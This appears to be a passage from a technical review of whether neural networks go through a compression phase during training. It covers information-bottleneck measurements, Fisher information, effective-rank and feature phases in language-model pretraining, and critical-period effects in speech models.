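Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed compression to the randomness of training. In their account, once the training error is low, the weights drift at random among the settings that keep it low. They argued that most of these settings leave the greatest possible uncertainty about the input given the activations, *H*(*X*|*T*). Since *H*(*X*) is fixed, maximising *H*(*X*|*T*) minimises *I*(*X*; *T*).

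Saxe and colleagues object that this confuses two kinds of randomness. Random changes in the weights produce a spread of possible networks across training runs. *H*(*X*|*T*), however, measures uncertainty about which input a single trained network has received. A network drawn at random from that spread need not have a high *H*(*X*|*T*).

They also removed the randomness by computing each gradient from the entire training set. The tanh networks compressed about as much as before, and the ReLU networks still did not. The change from a consistent to a noisy gradient, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had placed near epoch 350, was common and occurred even in networks that never compressed, including linear ones. Gradient noise was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for compression in these experiments, which leaves saturation as the better explanation for the original result.

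### Other measures, other phases

More recent work has often changed the quantity being measured instead of the estimator. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, repeated the standard binned measurement with five activation functions and found compression only with tanh. They then replaced the information about the input with a measure based on synergy, which is information that several inputs provide only in combination. For example, if a label records whether two binary digits differ, neither digit alone provides any information about it, but the two together determine it. With the new measure, they found a compression phase for all five functions, as well as in larger image classifiers and in a language model during fine-tuning.

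This does not establish the original claim, because a fall in one quantity cannot show that a different one fell. The new measure also still relies on binning, which Westphal and colleagues chose for speed because they needed an estimate at every epoch. They treat the results as relative trends rather than exact values.

Compression is also easy to confuse with the effects of a network's shape. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to reconstruct the input of each convolutional layer from its output in nine trained ImageNet classifiers. In seven of them, counting only layers with filters larger than one pixel, the recoverable share of the input's variance fell from nearly all in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last. But a layer that has fewer outputs than inputs, or uses ReLU, loses information whatever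 its weights are. When they compared trained layers with randomly weighted layers of the same shape, the difference was not consistent across networks. A deep layer that retains little of its input has therefore not necessarily learned to discard it. The study did not follow the networks during training, so it does not show when any loss occurs.

Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, found that two measures of compression can have quite different phases in the same training run. They used a recurrent network of 500 units with fixed random connections. Only a ten-dimensional bottleneck attached to it was trainable, and its task was to help predict the next step of a chaotic system. They summarised the bottleneck's activity as a three-dimensional representation *V* and defined

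$$\Psi = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_i I(X_t^i;V_{t+1}), \qquad \Lambda = 1 - \frac{I(\theta;F(V))}{I(\theta;F(X))}$$

State-space compression, Ψ, is high when the representation predicts its own next state better than the individual units *X*ⁱ do. In practice, Ψ includes a correction for information that pairs of units share. Parameter-space compression, Λ, compares networks that differ in settings θ, such as how quickly a unit's activity fades. *F*(*V*) measures how well the representation matches the true state of the chaotic system, and *F*(*X*) summarises the raw activity. Λ is 1 when the representation no longer shows which settings a network had.

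Λ rose from 0.78 to 0.96, starting immediately and completing half of the rise by about epoch 8. Ψ fell for about ten epochs before it recovered, and reached the halfway point of its rise only around epoch 40. The networks therefore had a single phase of increasing compression when judged by Λ, but two phases when judged by Ψ. In control runs, where the prediction targets were out of order or came from another sequence, Λ still rose to about 0.85 and Ψ still dipped, but Ψ did not recover. The early changes therefore occurred whether or not there was anything useful to learn, and only the later recovery depended on the task.

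Despite the name "parameter space", θ consists of settings that stay fixed during training, not the trained weights. Λ measures whether different networks arrive at the same representation, not how much information about the data their trained weights contain. Its steady rise is therefore not evidence against the rise and fall of information in the weights that Achille and colleagues found. Ψ concerns a representation's own future, so it also differs from the quantity in the information plane.

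### Weights instead of activations

Achille and colleagues avoid the worst of these problems by measuring the Fisher information in the weights. Saxe and colleagues suggest that treating the trained weights as the random quantity may sidestep the difficulty with deterministic networks. Fisher information needs no bins, because a classifier outputs probabilities, and a small change in a weight shifts them by a finite amount. It is also practical for networks with millions of weights, whereas Nothnagel and Geiger could make reliable estimates only for layers of about ten binary units.

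The trace does not entirely remove the arbitrary choice. Using it means assuming the same noise in every weight, which is similar to choosing a bin width, and its value depends on how the weights are scaled. Saxe and colleagues make a similar criticism of activation measures, using a family of linear networks that produce identical outputs but differ in their information about the input.

Saturation can also occur in the output layer. The Fisher trace of the earlier toy network with two weights eventually fell because growing weights pushed a squashing function into its flat region, which is much the same reason the binned information fell in the tanh unit above. An image classifier with ReLU units has no saturating hidden layers, but it still has a softmax output, so its Fisher information could fall late in training even if its hidden layers never compressed.

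Measuring the weights also loses the vertical axis of the information plane, *I*(*T*; *Y*), which shows whether a layer that loses information about the input keeps what it needs for the label. The Fisher trace has no counterpart to this, so when it falls, one has to infer from accuracy whether the network has discarded irrelevant detail or something useful. The trace also does not directly measure what the activations retain about an image, and the formal link between the two depends on adding noise to the weights, which nobody does in practice.

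A network can compress its activations without losing connections. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw no sign of vanishing connections in their network, even as its layers appeared to discard most of their information about the input. Their result therefore cannot support the idea that the second phase of training prunes a network.

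## Phases in the pretraining of language models

Pretraining is the long first stage in building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. Achille and colleagues' control network was trained on its 50,000 images 160 times, but a language model often goes through its data only once. The language model's loss also stays well above zero, because text isn't fully predictable. It therefore can't fit its whole training set first and reorganise afterwards, as a small image classifier might.

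Researchers have still found phases in pretraining, mostly in the activations. *The Shape of Learning* (2023) reports that the intrinsic dimension of language models' activations, roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe them, grew and then fell while performance steadily improved. It compares this with the rise and fall of information that Achille and colleagues described, but they measured information in the weights, so the resemblance is only an analogy.

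Most of the later studies use OLMo and Pythia, two families of models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training.

### Collapse, expansion and contraction

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many directions a model's activations use. They ran 15,000 pieces of text through each checkpoint, recorded the last layer's activations at the final token, and calculated how the variance was divided among directions at right angles to each other. If direction *i* has a share *p*ᵢ of the variance, the effective rank is

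$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Four directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 4. Shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 2.6, and shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 1.2.

Li and colleagues found three phases in both model families. The effective rank collapsed while the learning rate was ramping up at the start of training. At step 1,000, OLMo-2 7B still produced repetitive text that ignored its context. The effective rank then grew two- to threefold and later contracted. The loss curve did not show these changes, because the loss fell almost steadily throughout.

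To measure memorisation, the team compared Pythia's predictions with those of an ∞-gram model, which has no trained weights. The ∞-gram model finds the longest ending of the current text that also occurs in the training data and counts which tokens follow it there. Despite the model's name, these endings are usually short, and for questions from the TriviaQA quiz dataset, nearly 89% were at most five tokens long. The memorisation score is the rank correlation between the probabilities that the two models give to the answers. It therefore measures how well Pythia's predictions match the frequencies of mostly short token sequences in the training data.

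The memorisation score rose while the effective rank was expanding, peaked near the end of that phase, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both expansion and contraction. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose sharply only once the memorisation score had levelled off. Li and colleagues conclude that models learn short sequences during expansion and long-range context during contraction.

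TriviaQA is an awkward test of that conclusion because its questions ask for facts, so a higher score may come from better recall instead of better use of long contexts. The models may have done much of their memorising, in the everyday sense of the word, in the phase that Li and colleagues associate with generalisation.

A falling effective rank does not show that a model has forgotten anything. If four directions each have a variance of 1 and the first grows to 7, the effective rank falls from 4 to 2.6 although the other three are unchanged. Li and colleagues' ablation shows how much the weaker directions can matter. Pythia-1B answered 84% of SciQ questions correctly. Its score fell to 23%, about what guessing among four options would give, when they kept only the ten directions with the most variance, but was 85% when they removed those ten.

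They also reproduced the phases in a simple linear model with a softmax output. Its effective rank rose and then fell only when some classes were more common than others and the activations had fewer dimensions than there were classes. Both conditions hold for language models, which have large vocabularies dominated by a few common tokens. In the linear model, each direction grows in proportion to its current size, so the leading direction gains the most when the model finally learns the rare classes, as in the example with variances of 7 and 1. The effective rank never fell when they used squared error instead of cross-entropy.

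Contraction can also have drawbacks. Li and colleagues followed an 8-billion-parameter model through the later stages of its training and found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers lowered its effective rank. After this stage, the model solved more competition maths problems than before when given 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when given 256, which suggests that its answers had become less varied.

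### Information about tokens

*Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) applies the information plane to large language models. Earlier estimators needed too much memory or computing time for models of this size, so the paper uses an estimator called soft entropy. It scales every activation vector to the same length, compares each vector with 100 random reference directions, and divides the vector among those directions, giving closer ones larger shares. Averaging these shares over many tokens gives a distribution whose entropy is easy to calculate. The information about the input is the entropy over all tokens minus the average entropy over the occurrences of each token.

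Suppose there are only two reference directions and two equally common tokens. Activations for the first token count 90% towards one direction and 10% towards the other, and activations for the second token do the reverse. The overall split is even, so its entropy is 1 bit. The entropy for each token is 0.47 bits, so the estimated information is the difference, 0.53 bits. The true value is 1 bit, because the exact activations always distinguish the two tokens. The soft shares lose detail about the activations, much as bins did in the older dispute over compression. The estimates are therefore useful for comparing checkpoints but not as absolute amounts.

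In OLMo2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, Conklin and colleagues found an early expansion followed by a long, slow compression that began as the loss levelled off. The 1-billion-parameter model also expanded, but then oscillated and drifted away from what the paper treats as optimal compression. For the 7B model, the two phases also appeared with 50 reference directions instead of 100, and with two other sets of text.

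The meaning of "compression" here depends on the labels. In the simplest version, the input is the current token and the output is the next one. The estimated information about the current token falls if a word such as "bank" produces more varied activations across different sentences. A model that makes more use of context can therefore appear to compress, even if its activations contain more information overall. Conklin and colleagues also used labels of two, three and four tokens and again found two phases. But with three or four tokens, the information about the output fell as well, so the model was not simply discarding irrelevant input.

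The sample limits how far the labels can be extended. Each estimate uses 10,000 pieces of text, none longer than 512 tokens. Estimates for sequences of up to three tokens stabilise after about 5,000 pieces, but most four-token sequences are too rare to estimate reliably. The estimates also leave out the lengths of the activation vectors.

The bound on compression is simplified too. Calculating the true information-bottleneck limit was impractical for large vocabularies, so the team used a straight line on which the activations hold equal information about input and output. They measure closeness to it by the ratio

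$$\frac{I(Y;Z)}{I(X;Z)}$$

where *Z* stands for the activations, *X* for the input and *Y* for the output. This ratio cannot exceed 1 if everything the activations reveal about the output comes through *X*. That is true when *X* is the whole preceding text, but not when it is only the current token, because the activations also draw on earlier words. For single tokens, the line is therefore a reference point more than a strict limit.

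Across 47 finished models from six families, this ratio had a rank correlation of 0.52 with average scores on six benchmarks. Information about the next token was almost uncorrelated with the scores (0.08), while information about the current token was negatively correlated with them (−0.38). In better models, a larger share of the information was also about context. The main finding may therefore be that good models represent words in context, which is less surprising than a link between forgetting and ability.

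The correlation does not show that compressing more during training would improve a given model. The 47 models are also not independent cases, because models in the same family share data and methods. The scores correlated more strongly, at 0.76, with how much the activations reveal about whether human raters preferred a response.

### Small models and learning rates

The two studies disagree about small models. Li and colleagues report their three phases in Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters and in OLMo-2 1B. Conklin and colleagues suggest that models below about 7 billion parameters have difficulty compressing, but in their appendix the 1.4B Pythia model compresses while the 6.9B one is still expanding late in training.

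The amount of training data relative to model size fits these results better than size alone:

| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Estimated information late in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 43 | Still expanding |
| Pythia 1.4B | 210 | Compressing |
| OLMo2 7B | 570 | Compressing |
| OLMo2 1B | 4,000 | Oscillating, with no clear compression |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 6,500 | Some compression, but far from the line |

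The middle column is a rough calculation from the published sizes and token counts, and does not appear in the paper. Conklin and colleagues similarly think that Pythia 6.9B has seen too little data to start compressing, while OLMo2 1B may be too small to compress the data it has seen. A comparison of five models from three families cannot confirm this, because their data and training methods also differ.

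The disagreement may also come from differences in measurement. Li and colleagues used one activation vector per text, from the last layer, and their effective rank depends on the vectors' lengths. Conklin and colleagues averaged over all tokens and layers and used only the vectors' directions. A model could therefore contract by one measure and expand by the other. The two papers' results for OLMo-2 1B may be closer than they seem, because Li and colleagues mention in their fine-tuning experiments that longer pretraining of this model went with a higher effective rank.

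Learning-rate schedules could produce some of these phases. In the OLMo and Pythia models, the rate rises at the start and then declines for most of training. The initial collapse coincides with the rise, and Kalra and colleagues found that curvature in transformers changes with the schedule. A checkpoint from the middle of a run is also saved at a higher learning rate than the final one, so its weights are probably noisier. Differences between the two checkpoints could therefore come from more training, the lower rate, or both.

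The learning-rate schedule is unlikely to fully explain the contraction. The two Pythia models that Conklin and colleagues compared trained on the same data for the same number of steps, yet only the smaller one compressed. Li and colleagues' linear model has a fixed learning rate, and its effective rank still rises and falls. Both teams relied mainly on published checkpoints, so they could not vary the schedule of a large model. A direct test would train several copies of one model at a constant learning rate and start lowering the rate at a different point in each. If contraction always began when the rate started to fall, the schedule would be the likely cause.

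### When features form

Another approach is to track individual features, which are directions in the activations that respond to something recognisable, such as plural nouns. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) tracked features through 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used a crosscoder, an additional network that describes the activations of all the checkpoints with one shared set of features. It gives each feature a direction and a strength at every checkpoint.

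Most of the features that emerged during training began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Before that, the models had mainly learned how often tokens and pairs of tokens occur, and their loss had come close to the lowest value possible with this knowledge alone. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) likewise describes models learning short sequences early, then gradually refining their predictions with longer contexts.

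More complex features tended to appear later. Features that respond to the previous token mostly arose between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and those that help continue a repeated sequence mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. But across 100 randomly chosen features, the correlation between how complex a language model rated a feature and when that feature was strongest was only 0.31.

Ge and colleagues liken this sequence to the fitting and compression phases of the information-bottleneck theory, but their measurements fit that comparison poorly. They calculated how many dimensions the features occupy in total, counting a feature with its own direction as 1 and two features that share a direction as one half each. The total fell and then rose around the turning point, which resembles the collapse and expansion that Li and colleagues found, and no compression followed. Most features also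 persisted long after they had formed, which is hard to describe as forgetting.

Some features change their function during pretraining. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found Pythia features that began as detectors of particular tokens and later responded to abstract grammatical categories, even after accuracy had stopped improving. This kind of reorganisation makes features more general without necessarily removing information.

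Not all learning happens in one early phase, either. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) studied 12 linguistic properties, such as parts of speech and word frequency, in Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. They found the directions that a simple classifier could use to read each property, and measured how much of the loss's sensitivity to the activations lay along those directions. They subtracted the result for randomly assigned labels to exclude directions that only identify words.

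For most grammatical and semantic properties, this sensitivity peaked between steps 64 and 1,000 and then declined, although the classifiers could still detect the property. For several measures of word frequency, sensitivity rose again later in training. The first peak came before the classifier's steepest improvement for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. A single curve for the whole network would average over these differences between properties.

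Functions can also move between layers. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes a two-layer language model in which, at about step 8,500, a component in the first layer predicted "ago" after phrases such as "one year". By step 50,000, a component in the second layer had taken over this role. This happened during ordinary training, with no change in the data. The example is small and starts fairly early in training, so it doesn't show whether such moves are still possible late in the pretraining of a large model.

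### Sensitivity of the weights

Achille and colleagues' claims are about Fisher information in the weights, which none of these activation measurements can replace. No one seems to have published a curve of the Fisher trace on ordinary text for the whole pretraining of a large language model. The closest is Ji and colleagues' curve for Pythia-1B, which was measured on strings of brackets. The study of the two-layer model also estimated the trace during training, and the result was similar to the trace of the Hessian but noisier. *FUN with Fisher* (2023) tracked the trace only while language models were being fine-tuned for new languages.

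Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) provide indirect evidence in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run, and then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The noise increased perplexity (the exponential of the loss) more in models that had trained for longer.

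This comes close to measuring the Fisher trace, although the noise was not always small and Springer and colleagues recorded the loss instead of the shift in predictions. Their result therefore suggests that the trace rose throughout pretraining, with no reorganisation phase. This agrees with the rising curvature that Kalra and colleagues found in larger models. In Pythia-1B, however, the trace fell for most of training, perhaps because the models and test data were so different.

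Springer and colleagues also derive this growing sensitivity in a linear network with two *d*-by-*d* weight matrices, which learns features in order of strength. If every weight receives noise of variance γ², learning one more feature of strength σ changes the noisy network's loss by

$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma)\,\sigma$$

With *d* = 100 and γ = 0.05, the threshold 2*d*γ² is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 1 lowers the loss by 0.5 despite the noise. Learning one of strength 0.3 raises the loss by 0.06, because the added sensitivity to noise increases the loss more than the feature reduces it. Without noise, learning either feature would lower the loss, so longer training can improve a model while making it more sensitive to noise.

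**Fine-tuning after long pretraining.** The same trade-off appeared when Springer and colleagues fine-tuned a published model, OLMo-1B, to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on instruction following and about 2% lower on a reasoning test than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been better before fine-tuning. OLMo-7B showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

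Differences in learning rate between the published checkpoints could have affected this comparison. The small models did not have this problem, and they also showed the decline. At a fixed fine-tuning rate, longer pretraining led to more damage to what the model had learned in pretraining. Choosing the best rate for each model prevented the decline on some tasks but not on others. A lower rate protects earlier learning but can also limit how well the model learns the new task.

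This damage is only partly a loss of plasticity. Much of it is forgetting, since fine-tuning made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. But in two of the small-model experiments, performance on the new task also declined after very long pretraining, even at the best learning rate, which is closer to the loss of plasticity in continual learning. Neither result shows whether the models could redistribute information among their layers.

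Li and colleagues later fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B on one of the same instruction datasets. With longer pretraining, the loss on that dataset kept falling, so the model did not become worse at learning the new task, but the loss on a different set of conversations levelled off or rose slightly. In comparisons with models tuned on the other dataset, these models' share of wins fell from 14% to 9% as pretraining went on. Comparisons between late checkpoints all tuned on the first dataset were about even. Longer pretraining seems to have made the model more sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data, without making it a worse chat model overall.

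### First and second languages

Critical periods are more familiar from human language learning. People who start a second language late usually find it harder to reach a native level, and children who stop hearing their first language early are more likely to forget it. In *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) looked for both effects in HuBERT, a model that learns from speech without transcripts. They trained it on recordings of parents talking to young children, first for 5,000 to 120,000 steps in one language and then for 120,000 steps in another, pairing English with Japanese or French. They tested how well it could tell apart English sounds, such as the vowels in "dig" and "dog".

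Neither effect appeared. Starting English later generally led to equal or better results in it. When English was the first language, models that had trained on it for longer lost more of their accuracy afterwards. This second comparison provides limited evidence, because models that had barely learned English had little accuracy to lose and could still gain from further practice with speech.

Early training did have a lasting effect. After 120,000 steps in English, the models that had begun with another language were all less accurate than those trained only on English. The first language thus acted somewhat like a deficit in Achille and colleagues' sense. But the harm was greatest when the first phase was short, whereas longer blurring did more damage to image classifiers. In the second phase, HuBERT learned to predict labels that the researchers had derived from the first-language model,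 and longer first-language training may have produced better labels, which may explain the difference.

Koga and colleagues note that earlier work on text models also found neither effect unless the researchers deliberately reduced the models' plasticity. They take this to support the view that biological maturation causes critical periods in people. The evidence is narrow for such a broad conclusion, since their study tested one type of speech model on one task, with two runs per setting. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty pretraining runs, uses "critical" learning phase to mean a period of rapid improvement in text models, rather than one in which poor data cause lasting harm.

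Plantinga and colleagues, who found traces of a forgotten language in the lowest layers of speech recognition models, draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that ordinary learning can produce effects like those of a critical period, because changing the early layers would disrupt the later layers that depend on them. This resembles the explanation for lasting damage from blur, but their models could still learn. A model switched from German to French needed 30% fewer updates to reach 80% accuracy in French than one trained from scratch.

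On average, the traces roughly doubled as first-language training increased from 3,400 to 5,000 updates, peaked by about 6,700, and had begun to shrink by 8,400. But in one of the four language pairs, English followed by French, they kept growing. Some of what remained was not specific to the lost language, since models that had started with English instead of German also retained some ability to distinguish German sounds.

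Switching languages may be too mild a deficit to test the original claim, since it leaves fine acoustic detail intact. Training on muffled speech first and clear speech later would be closer to the experiments with blurred images, because the network would initially lack that detail.
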